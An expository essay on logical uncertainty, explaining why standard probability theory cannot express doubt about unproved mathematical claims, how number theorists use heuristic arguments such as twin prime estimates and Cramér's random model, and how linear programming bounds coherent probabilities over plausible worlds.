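# How a reasoner can use known mathematics to form expectations about unproved claims

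## Why ordinary probability theory cannot be unsure about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts or rules that a person already knows. A student can know how to compute the decimal digits of π and still have no idea whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, so she needs no more information about the outside world and only has to do the arithmetic. A programmer who has read every line of a program but has not run it is in much the same position, and so are mathematicians with the Riemann hypothesis, for which they have a good deal of evidence but no proof.

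Standard probability theory requires the claim "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" to have probability 1 or 0, whether or not anyone has worked out which. This rules out 10%, even though that figure seems sensible for the student, who knows no reason to favour any of the ten digits.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs may still not know its output. If the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, her uncertainty is empirical, and no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. She may instead know the input but not have had time to work out the result, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. In that case, thinking alone can and should change her mind. Using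 a laptop feels like making an observation, but the laptop only carries out steps she could have done by hand. Most practical situations involve both kinds of uncertainty.

### How certainty spreads from 1 + 1 = 2

The difficulty takes only a few lines to derive, using some vocabulary from logic. A *sentence* is a claim written in a formal language, such as "program p outputs 0 on input 7". A *proof* is a finite chain of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and its last line is a *theorem*. A *theory* is a set of sentences together with all their consequences. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, consists of some axioms about addition, multiplication and induction, and everything that follows from them. A theory is *complete* if, for every sentence, it contains either the sentence or its negation. Kurt Gödel's 1931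 work established that Peano arithmetic is not complete. Its axioms are still enough to prove what any program that finishes will output, and therefore to prove the value of every digit of π.

Probabilities for sentences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, given the logical relations among the sentences. For example, someone who gives 30% to "program p outputs 0 on input 7" must give 70% to its negation to be coherent.

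Now suppose that A implies B. There are two ways for B to be true, and they exclude each other: along with A, or without it. The first has the same probability as A itself, because B holds whenever A does. Adding the two gives

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

This is harmless in ordinary cases. If a digit is a 7 then it is odd, so "odd" must be at least as probable as "7".

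The trouble starts with theorems. Logicians count "A implies B" as false only when A is true and B is false. If B is a theorem, that cannot happen, whatever A may be. Every sentence therefore implies every theorem, even when the two have nothing to do with each other, and in particular "1 + 1 = 2" implies them all. Any sane reasoner gives "1 + 1 = 2" probability 1. So for any theorem B,

1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(B),

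and B has probability 1 as well. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, B is a theorem and has probability 1. If it is some other digit, the negation of B is a theorem, and B has probability 0.

The argument applies whether or not anyone has found the proof, even if the shortest proof would fill a library. A coherent reasoner has to know every logical consequence of what it knows, an assumption called *logical omniscience*. Such a reasoner can assign intermediate probabilities only to arithmetical sentences that the axioms leave undecided, so it cannot be unsure about a question that an afternoon's calculation would settle.

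Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, drew this consequence for his own system and regretted it. He considered the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7. He thought it natural, at least for betting, to give this a probability of about 1/10, but conceded that his theory, like most others, obliged him to reject that judgment. He thought the problem mattered in practice, because people doing applied mathematics or playing chess often save time by assuming a theorem they consider very likely. For instance, they assume that a term of a convergent sequence is near the limit merely because it is close to the two terms before it. Good suggested weakening one axiom so that it would apply only to connections the reasoner has already seen.

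### Why new evidence does not help

One might hope that a reasoner could start with ignorance about mathematics and let evidence do the rest. The usual account of learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who becomes certain of some evidence E, and learns nothing else, should replace her probability for any statement with her earlier probability for that statement given E. For a hypothesis H, Bayes' theorem supplies the number:

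P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

The formula needs P(E given H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which depends on what the hypothesis implies. Sometimes the implication is obvious. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology*, the hypothesis that all ravens are black gives probability 100% to the prediction that any sample of ravens will be entirely black. Other implications have to be calculated. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newtonian mechanics could not explain, and physicists took this as strong evidence for general relativity once a calculation showed that the new theory accounted for it. A perfect Bayesian would have considered every hypothesis and worked out all its consequences from the start, so old evidence could never raise its confidence in a new theory. Philosophers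 call this the problem of old evidence. Clark Glymour raised it in 1980, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as closely tied to logical omniscience.

Mathematical evidence fares worse still. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture is the stronger claim that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that Zhang's result tempted them to become more confident of it. A coherent reasoner has no such temptation. Write T for Zhang's theorem and C for the conjecture. Since T is a theorem, P(T) was 1 all along, and

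P(C given T) = P(C and T) / P(T) = P(C).

Mathematicians learn from each other's proofs and adjust their expectations about open questions accordingly. Under ordinary probability theory, however, a proof never provides new information.

### The argument from bets

One could reply that omniscience is an ideal, and that falling short of it is a failure of rationality like any other. The best-known support for this reply is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person considers fair by her own probabilities but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she gives a 60% probability to a digit being odd and 60% to it being even. She will then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is odd, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is even. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $1.20 to get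 $1 back and loses 20 cents either way. The argument is supposed to show that a rational person's probabilities must be coherent, because otherwise they would allow a Dutch book.

This applies to the student who gives 10% to the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. She will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. A bookie who has computed the digit buys the ticket from her if the digit is a 7 and makes 90 cents. Otherwise, he sells her the ticket and keeps her 10 cents. She is certain to lose in the strict sense, because the digit could not have been anything else, so this counts as a Dutch book. As Ellery Eells observed in 1990, the bookie needs only to know a logical fact that the bettor does not, and a bettor who wants to be safe has to be logically omniscient.

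The argument seems to prove less here than in the case of odd and even. In that case the student could have noticed that her own figures contradicted each other, but here she has lost to somebody who did some work that she had not done. A bookie who had peeked at a coin would also beat her, and nobody would call her irrational for that. The coin bet fails to count as a Dutch book only because the coin could have landed the other way. So the definition assumes the point in dispute, that ignorance of arithmetic is a defect in reasoning while ignorance of a coin toss is ordinary ignorance.

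Ordinary probability theory also ignores the effort that calculation takes. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, took up the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he asked for an extension of the theory that would account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Hacking, and later Eells, wanted a weaker version of the betting argument, with demands that a limited reasoner could hope to meet. Logical induction, the method that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, follows this approach by considering only betting strategies that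 a reasonably fast program could carry out. It requires that no such strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited loss.

### What a better theory would have to do

A theory for limited reasoners must distinguish what a reasoner already knows from what it could find out by thinking for longer. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to find out whether a long sum of ones is even. To model this, Garrabrant and colleagues use a *deductive process*, a procedure that outputs more and more theorems over time. An informal example is a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database. A more exact example is the process that by day n has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

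A *plausible world* is an assignment of true or false to sentences that contradicts nothing proved so far. Take the sentences "program p outputs 0 on input 7" and "program p outputs 1 on input 7". Before anything is proved about them, there are four ways to assign truth values. A proof that p has only one output rules out the assignment that makes both true, leaving three. At most one of these is right and the others are impossible, but the reasoner cannot yet tell which. Spreading probability over impossible worlds is less improper than it may sound. Although anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, mathematicians still think sensibly about such cases. For example, they say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind now known not to exist, rather than that every statement would be true.

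Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen demands that writers on the subject have made of a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. Five of them matter most here.

1. A program should be able to carry the method out. This excludes more than one might expect, including a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues with otherwise attractive properties, which no program can even approximate.
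2. The probabilities should respect relations that the reasoner already knows. Once it knows that p has only one output, its probabilities for "outputs 0" and "outputs 1" should add up to no more than 100%, even though it has not run p.
3. Where the reasoner knows nothing better, it should go by the frequency with which similar claims are true, and so give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is too large for it to compute the digit.
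4. It should not be certain of anything without proof. Bayesian updating never moves a probability away from 0 or 1, so a mistaken certainty would be permanent for a reasoner that learns in that way.
5. Its probabilities should become coherent in the limit, as the time for thinking grows without bound.

The last demand is weak by itself. A reasoner could give 100% to both outputs of p until it finished running the program, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. The second demand is therefore needed too. Requiring full coherence from the first day would be too strong, because the reasoner would already give probability 1 to theorems that nobody had proved, which the fourth demand forbids. It would also conflict with the first demand, because logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can separate all the provable sentences of arithmetic from all the refutable ones.

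Observed frequencies can also conflict with known relations between claims. Suppose that claims of one sort have been true 70% of the time and claims of another sort 60% of the time, and that the reasoner then learns that one particular claim of the first sort excludes one of the second. The probabilities of two claims that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 100%, but these add up to 130%. At least one has to be lowered, and neither track record shows which. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, published before *Logical Induction* by the same institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summed up a year's work on the problem. The researchers had found separate ways to match frequencies and to respect known relations, but found it difficult to do both at once.

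The five demands above cannot be combined with a sixth that looks just as reasonable. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that as a reasoner sees more instances of a universal claim hold, and in the limit sees them all, it should approach certainty that the claim is true. No method can do this while also being computable and coherent in the limit. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that the conflict remains even if the reasoner needs only a very weak form of coherence, so long as it also avoids certainty without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues drop Gaifman's demand and keep the others. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true but has no proof, their reasoner could see it hold for one even number after another, forever, and its confidence would still settle at some value below 1.

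## How number theorists estimate answers they cannot prove

Number theorists routinely assign probabilities to facts that their axioms already settle. A common case is whether some large number N is prime, meaning that nothing divides it except 1 and itself. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, suggests a probability of about 1/ln N for anyone who has not yet tried dividing N by anything, where ln is the natural logarithm. This estimate comes from the prime number theorem, which gives the frequency of primes among numbers near N. Near one million, ln N is about 13.8, so roughly 7% of the numbers there are prime.

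With a few more known facts, the same starting point yields estimates for much harder questions. Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning a *heuristic argument*. It supports an estimate of a quantity but doesn't prove a bound on it. One example is estimating the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. No one has proved whether there are infinitely many, but a computer can count those below one million, so we can check an estimate for that range against the exact count.

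### Twin primes below one million

A first estimate treats n and n + 2 as unrelated. Each is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so both are prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², which is about 1 in 191 near one million. Adding up these probabilities for all n up to one million (in practice, with an integral) gives about 6,247 pairs. The true count is 8,169 (Caldwell, 2021, *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*; The Prime Pages, *Twin Primes*), so the estimate is 24% too low.

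This estimate is missing something, because the same sum would also predict over 6,000 prime pairs of the form n and n + 1. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Caldwell corrects the estimate one prime at a time. For each prime p, he calculates the ratio of how often p divides neither n nor n + 2 to how often p would divide neither of two unrelated numbers.

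Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so n and n + 2 are both odd half of the time, which doubles the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2, this requires n to leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, since remainder 0 makes n divisible by 3 and remainder 1 makes n + 2 divisible by 3. That happens a third of the time, so the estimate is also multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Every larger prime p likewise rules out two remainders, which gives a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

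| Facts used | New factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of primes only | none | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all other primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |
| True count | | 8,169 |

The factors approach 1 so quickly that their product converges to about 1.3203. The final estimate is only 1% too high, but the first correction, from 6,247 to 12,494, moved the estimate further from the true value. Accounting for a true and relevant fact can make an estimate less accurate until other facts are also included.

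Multiplying the factors together also needs a justification. In *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, Casselman points to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that every combination of remainders for different primes occurs equally often. For example, any 15 consecutive numbers include each combination of a remainder for 3 and a remainder for 5 exactly once. This independence is proved, but the further assumption that nothing besides divisibility connects n with n + 2 is not.

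The assumption has passed some demanding tests. If the gap is 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 instead of 2, each of the primes 3, 5 and 7 divides both numbers or neither, which changes the factors for those primes. The method then predicts 3.2 times as many pairs as for twins. Caldwell reports 26,178 such pairs below one million, against a prediction of 26,358. There are more than a trillion pairs of twin primes up to 10¹⁵, and the estimate is off by less than one part in a million. *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) presents statistics in support of the formula for numbers up to 10⁶⁰⁰.

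As the limit on n rises, the estimated number of twin primes grows without bound. If the estimate stays roughly right, there are infinitely many pairs, but no one has proved that it does. Mathematicians have proved that the true count is eventually at most three and a half times the estimate, but not that it is at least some fixed fraction of the estimate. Every count so far would be the same if the last pair came after 10⁷⁰⁰, and some other patterns in number theory fail only at very large numbers. The calculation gives a good reason to expect infinitely many twin primes, but it does not bring a proof any closer.

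### Cramér's random primes

In 1936 Harald Cramér used the frequency of primes to build a random model of them. The model selects each whole number n from 3 upwards independently, with probability 1/ln n. If almost every set selected this way has some property, one guesses that the primes have it too. The model agrees with the prime number theorem. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the model also gives the right number of primes between X and X plus slightly more than the square root of X.

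The coins ignore divisibility, so about half of the model's "primes" are even. *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes* (2018) mentions the obvious objection that x and x + 1 can both turn out prime in the model. For about fifty years, mathematicians generally thought this flaw was harmless if they used the model for suitable questions, and the number of primes in a short stretch seemed to be one. Near 10¹⁰⁰, for instance, ln x is about 230, so a stretch of length (ln x)³ contains about 12 million numbers. The model predicts about 53,000 primes among them, give or take a few hundred. For larger x, the variation shrinks towards 0% of the expected number.

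Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the real primes behave differently from the model. For any fixed power of ln x above the first, there are intervals of that length, arbitrarily far out, that contain more primes than expected by some fixed percentage, and others that contain fewer. The percentage is extremely small, according to *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026), but it does not shrink to zero as x grows, which the model requires it to do.

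The model again leaves out a fact about divisibility. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) traces the disagreement to the model's even spread of primes over all remainders. If we strike out the multiples of 2 and 3, for example, a third of all numbers survive, so four consecutive numbers contain 1⅓ survivors on average. But the stretch from 5 to 8 contains two, 5 and 7, while the stretch from 8 to 11 contains only 11. The pattern repeats every six numbers, so the stretches of four starting at 11, 17, 23 and so on also contain two survivors. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees an even mixture of remainders over a complete cycle, but a short stretch covers only part of one. Maier used many more primes, found stretches with a slight surplus or shortage of survivors, and shifted them by whole cycles. He then used theorems about primes in arithmetic progressions to show that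 the shifted stretches had a similar surplus or shortage of primes.

In *Primes in short intervals* (2020), Granville and Lumley repair the model by removing the multiples of small primes before choosing primes at random. They give the remaining numbers a higher probability of being prime, so that the overall frequency is still right. If they removed only the multiples of 2 and 3, for example, each remaining number would be prime with probability 3/ln n. The repaired model still predicts the prime number theorem, and it also predicts the right numbers of prime pairs. However, no model of this kind with independent choices can reproduce the average squared error of one version of the prime number theorem.

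These failures hardly matter for rougher questions. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is one billion. About one number in a billion is prime there, so they expect roughly 1,000 primes and are quite confident that the figure is between 500 and 2,000, although a proof might require an impossibly long computation. This habit of treating quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them is called the *presumption of independence*, and their paper is part of formal work that tries to turn it into an algorithm.

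### The abc conjecture and other predictions

Number theorists can also use heuristic arguments on questions where counting cases helps much less. Take positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor, such that a + b = c. Their radical is the product of the different primes that divide any of them. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is 30, slightly less than c. The abc conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed around 1985, limits how often c can be much larger than the radical. Under the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, only finitely many such triples have c greater than the radical raised to that exponent. If common factors were allowed, there would be infinitely many exceptions, because 2^k + 2^k = 2^(k+1) has radical 2 for every k.

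The standard heuristic argument for the conjecture is a count of exceptions in which c lies between N and 2N and the radical is at most, say, N^0.9.

1. There are roughly N^0.9 ways to choose radicals for a, b and c that multiply to no more than this.
2. It is a proved fact that the number of whole numbers up to N with a given radical grows more slowly than any power of N. So there are still only about N^0.9 candidates for a, b and c themselves.
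3. Now assume that a + b has nothing to do with c. Both are numbers of about the size of N, so they are equal with probability about 1/N.
4. The expected number of exceptions is therefore about N^0.9/N, or N^−0.1.

Each doubling of N reduces that number by about 7%, so the expected total over all doublings is finite, and one expects only finitely many exceptions. The same conclusion holds for any exponent below 1 in place of 0.9.

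This whole argument depends on the third step, and a similar assumption fails for a closely related equation, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. The same method correctly predicts infinitely many solutions for squares, and it predicts only finitely many for fourth and higher powers. For cubes, each doubling of the size limit adds about the same number of expected solutions, so the predicted total grows slowly without limit, but there are no solutions in positive whole numbers. The count ignores an algebraic structure that relates the cubic equation's solutions to one another. Nobody has noticed a comparable structure in a + b = c, which is some reassurance, though one might still exist. Shinichi Mochizuki has claimed a proof of the abc conjecture since 2012, and *Easy as ABC* (2022) still described it as a claim.

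A heuristic can treat some outcomes as more likely than others. Yuan mentions the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics, which concern number fields, systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions. Each field has a class number, which measures how far its whole numbers fail to factor into primes in only one way. The class number is the size of an algebraic object called a group, and Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra gave less weight to groups with more symmetries. For fields formed by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions, under their rule 3 should divide about 44% of class numbers, compared with a third if all remainders on division by 3 were equally likely.

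### Why mathematicians believe what they have not proved

Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes holds in every case up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, thinks this alone would leave some doubt, since the smallest counterexample to a claim can be very large. He finds it far more persuasive that the repaired random model predicts *how many* ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. For instance, it predicts that multiples of 3 have about twice as many ways as other even numbers, and tables closely match such predictions. Any of these predictions could have been wrong, as could the model's predictions about twin primes.

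The claim that primes behave like the random model more or less implies Goldbach's conjecture, so it cannot be more probable than the conjecture. According to Gowers, it can still support the conjecture because a mathematician may be more confident of the general claim before she notices the connection. Once she learns that the general claim (A) implies Goldbach's conjecture (B), the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) requires her to raise her confidence in Goldbach to match. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield quotes a similar case from the mathematician John Morgan. Experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them of both, though it had no direct bearing on Poincaré's.

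Gowers also relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number, and this has an explanation in advanced number theory. If the digits of π contained only finitely many 7s, that too would need an explanation, and nobody can imagine one. By "probably true", Gowers means that there is probably no argument of the kind needed to make the statement false, judging by how often such arguments turn up in similar cases.

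Which cases count as similar depends on what one knows. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million, and gave the result a 7% chance of being prime. The result was 1,006,441. Anyone who sees this number can quickly tell that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 27% under the correction used in the repaired model. Each estimate is reasonable given the knowledge behind it. The number is prime. It is much less clear which cases resemble the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers gives it at least a 90% chance of being true, while Andrew Odlyzko, who has computed vast numbers of cases, is agnostic because the function in the hypothesis settles into its typical behaviour very slowly.

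### How much Zhang's theorem should count

Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Others have since reduced that distance to 246, according to the online encyclopedia MathWorld. Casselman considers Zhang's theorem conceptually very close to the twin prime conjecture, though he presumes that current methods cannot reduce the distance to 2.

An old maxim, which *Is it plausible* (2023) calls reasoning from consequence, is to gain confidence in a claim when it implies true things. George Pólya refined it in 1954: the gain is large if the consequence was improbable in itself, and small if it was likely anyway. Gowers derives both cases from Bayes' theorem. With C for the twin prime conjecture and T for Zhang's theorem, which C implies, the formula is

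P(C given T) = P(C) / [P(C) + P(T given not C) × P(not C)].

Suppose that before Zhang's theorem was proved, two people each had 90% confidence in the twin prime conjecture. One trusts the random model. She thought that even if twin primes ran out, there was a 95% chance that at least one of the nearly 35 million other even gaps covered by the theorem would recur forever. The proof raises her confidence in the conjecture to 90.5%. The other thought twin primes could run out only if something kept all large primes far apart, so he gave the theorem only a 10% chance of being true if the conjecture was false. His confidence rises to 99%. Her view seems better supported, since counts for other gaps fit the model about as well as counts for twins. If so, Zhang's theorem should raise confidence in the conjecture only slightly. The later improvement of the bound from 70 million to 246 leaves just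 122 other gaps, so it should raise confidence slightly more.

But this is a judgment about how a conjecture might fail, and no standard rule supplies the number. Ordinary probability theory allows no rise, since T is a theorem. Track records do not help much either, because there is no long list of similar conjectures. *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) explains why judging a method by its accuracy does not determine what probability to give a single conjecture. If the Riemann hypothesis is the only question, the best possible program just prints the right answer, 1 or 0. If it is one of infinitely many questions, the program's answer to it does not affect its long-run accuracy.

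A proof that two conjectures exclude each other is easier to use, because it means a mathematician's probabilities for them can add up to no more than 100%. Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that any pattern of gaps between primes recurs forever unless divisibility by some prime rules it out. They also conjectured that no run of k consecutive numbers contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to k, which sounds plausible because primes become rarer. Mathematicians had verified the second conjecture for k up to 500 by 1974, but Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved in 1972 that at least one of the two is false. Caldwell gives the example of a pattern of 4,954 numbers that Tony Forbes found, which spans a width of 48,098. No prime rules it out, so the first conjecture implies that it occurs among the primes. That would violate the second, because there are fewer than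 4,954 primes up to 48,098. Most mathematicians still believe the first conjecture and have given up the second.

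## Known theorems as limits on a set of probabilities

The two Hardy–Littlewood conjectures contradict each other, which rules out certain pairs of probabilities for them. The same method works for any finite list of sentences. Given the proved relations among the sentences and the probabilities the reasoner already holds for some of them, it gives the range of probabilities still possible for another sentence.

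Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, traces the problem to George Boole, who in 1854 defined the aim of probability theory as finding the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it.

### Weighted averages of plausible worlds

Suppose a mathematician is interested in two conjectures, A and B, and a colleague has circulated a long, unchecked proof that A implies B. There are eight ways to label the sentences A, B and "A implies B" as true or false. Only four are consistent, because "A implies B" is false exactly when A is true and B is false.

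| World | A | A implies B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | true | false |

The mathematician spreads a total weight of 1 over these worlds, according to how likely she finds each one. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) describes the same example geometrically. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, each world is a point in three-dimensional space, and every way of spreading the weight gives a weighted average of the four points. These averages fill a solid with the worlds at its corners. A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when its point lies inside the solid or on its surface.

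Suppose she gives 0.8 to A and 0.9 to "A implies B". The implication fails only in world 2, so world 2 must have weight 0.1. Worlds 1 and 2 together have weight 0.8, so world 1 has 0.7. Worlds 3 and 4 can share the remaining 0.2 in any proportion. Since B is true in worlds 1 and 3, its probability can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, ask whether someone can give 0.8 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.6 to "A implies B". The same calculation limits B to between 0.4 and 0.6, so B cannot have probability 0.3.

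If referees confirm the colleague's proof, world 2 is removed from the list. With the probability of A still at 0.8, the range for B becomes 0.8 to 1. Other theorems also remove worlds; a proof of B, for example, removes every world in which B is false. A proof provides new information here, unlike in ordinary probability theory, because the list of worlds depends on what she has proved so far.

For longer lists a computer can do the arithmetic. The unknowns are the weights of the worlds, and they have to meet two conditions:

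1. No weight is negative, and all the weights add up to 1.
2. For each sentence that already has a probability, the weights of the worlds in which it is true add up to that probability.

The computer then finds the smallest and largest possible total weight of the worlds in which the further sentence is true. The total and the constraints are all sums of unknown weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve. *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues, 1999) credits this formulation to Theodore Hailperin, who published it in 1965. Several others, including Nilsson, reached it later.

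Bruno de Finetti proved that the allowed probabilities for the further sentence form an interval that includes its endpoints, which may be a single point or empty. He called this result the fundamental theorem of probability. The allowed values have no gaps because if one set of weights gives B a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.9, an equal mixture of the two meets the same conditions and gives 0.8. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, extend the theorem so that the input can include bounds ("A is at least 0.8") and orderings ("A is more probable than B").

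An empty interval means that the probabilities already held are incoherent. De Finetti's Dutch book theorem, which Mundici also proves, shows that this happens exactly when a bettor can choose stakes that make money in every world on the list. Coherence therefore depends on which worlds are listed. The student who gave a 10% probability to a digit of π being 7 faced a sure loss only because the standard argument leaves out worlds that are impossible for reasons she has not discovered. If the list contains all her plausible worlds, the digit is a 7 in some of them but not in others, and no choice of stakes makes her lose in all of them. She only has to avoid bets that are certain to lose given what she has already proved.

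### A program that outputs one digit

Suppose a reasoner has proved that program p outputs exactly one digit from 0 to 9, but has not had time to run it. She has also proved that the output is even if and only if some other claim C is true, and she has good grounds for giving C a probability of 0.3. Her list contains twelve sentences: one of the form "p outputs 4" for each digit, "the output is even", and C. There are 4,096 ways to label these sentences true or false, but only ten are plausible worlds, because the digit determines whether the output is even and therefore whether C is true.

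The lemma requires the weights of the worlds for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to add up to 0.3. The probability of output 4 can range from 0, if the other even digits have all of that weight, to 0.3, if they have none. Each odd digit can have any probability from 0 to 0.7.

If she knows of no relevant difference between the even digits, she might divide the 0.3 equally and give 0.06 to each. The odd digits would get 0.14 each by the same reasoning. This symmetry is an assumption she adds to the lemma, and many other divisions fit the lemma just as well. She cannot avoid the assumption by always taking the middle of each digit's range, because the even digits would then get 0.15 each, for a total of 0.75 instead of 0.3.

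Suppose she then learns that p squares a large number and outputs the last digit of the result. No square ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8, which rules out four worlds. Dividing the probability equally among 0, 4 and 6 gives output 4 a probability of 0.1. She may also notice that a square ends in 4 when the original number ends in 2 or 8, but ends in 0 only when the original number does. Squares therefore end in 4 twice as often as in 0, and as often as in 6, which suggests 0.12. This is double her original estimate, but the range is still 0 to 0.3. As Nilsson points out, extra constraints can shrink the set of allowed probabilities but never enlarge it, so a value excluded by the known relations stays excluded as long as she keeps her earlier probabilities.

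A known frequency fixes the sum of a set of probabilities but not the individual values. There are exactly 21 primes between 100 and 200. Someone who knows only this count must make her probabilities for "101 is prime", "102 is prime" and so on add up to 21, but any one of them can be anything from 0 to 1. Giving each number a probability of about 21% relies on treating them all alike, which is no longer justified once she notices that 102 is even.

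### When a proof contradicts earlier probabilities

Suppose a reasoner gives one claim a probability of 0.6 and another 0.5, then learns that they can't both be true. Three worlds remain plausible: only the first claim is true, only the second is true, or neither is. Her probabilities add up to 1.1, which is more than the maximum of 1, so the linear program has no solution until she lowers at least one of them.

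Nilsson suggests moving an incoherent set of probabilities to a nearby coherent one. If we measure distance in the usual way, by adding the squares of the changes, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, because splitting the excess of 0.1 equally gives the smallest sum. There is always exactly one nearest coherent set. Mundici proves uniqueness by noting that if two coherent sets were equally near, their average would also be coherent and would be nearer than either.

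This repair also makes her more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be, if we score her by adding the squared errors of her two probabilities. If the first claim is true, for example, the repair reduces her total error from 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 to 0.405.

The equal split assumes that the two original probabilities deserve the same trust. Both Nilsson and Hansen et al. allow larger changes to some probabilities than to others. For example, if changes to the second claim's probability count four times as much, the repaired values are 0.52 and 0.48. The same choice arises when a mathematician has given 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B, and someone then proves that A implies B. The nearest consistent probabilities are 0.65 for both. She would raise B to 0.7 only if she had much better grounds for her view of A.

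Hansen and colleagues describe two other repairs. One widens the allowed ranges by the smallest total amount. This leaves a tie in the example of the two exclusive claims, because the total widening is 0.1 whether she takes it all from one claim or splits it between them. The other repair discards as few of the probabilities as possible. If she discards the second claim's 0.5, the first claim stays at 0.6 and the second can have any value from 0 to 0.4.

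The *maximum entropy* rule is to choose the coherent weights with the highest entropy. The entropy of a set of weights is −Σ w log w, summed over the worlds, and it is largest when the weights are as even as the conditions allow. In the digit example, the rule gives the symmetrical answer, 0.06 for each even digit. In the example with A and B, it divides the undetermined 0.2 equally between worlds 3 and 4, which gives B a probability of 0.8.

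Maximum entropy cannot repair incoherent probabilities, because no coherent weights produce them. But the reasoner could have applied it before she learned of the exclusion. It would have treated the claims as independent, with weight 0.3 on both being true, 0.3 on only the first, 0.2 on only the second and 0.2 on neither. The proof rules out the world in which both are true. If she scales up the other weights to add up to 1, as in Bayesian updating, the claims end up with probabilities of about 0.43 and 0.29.

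| What is true | Squared error at 0.6 and 0.5 | At the nearest point, 0.55 and 0.45 | At 0.43 and 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.408 |
| Second claim | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.694 |
| Neither | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.265 |

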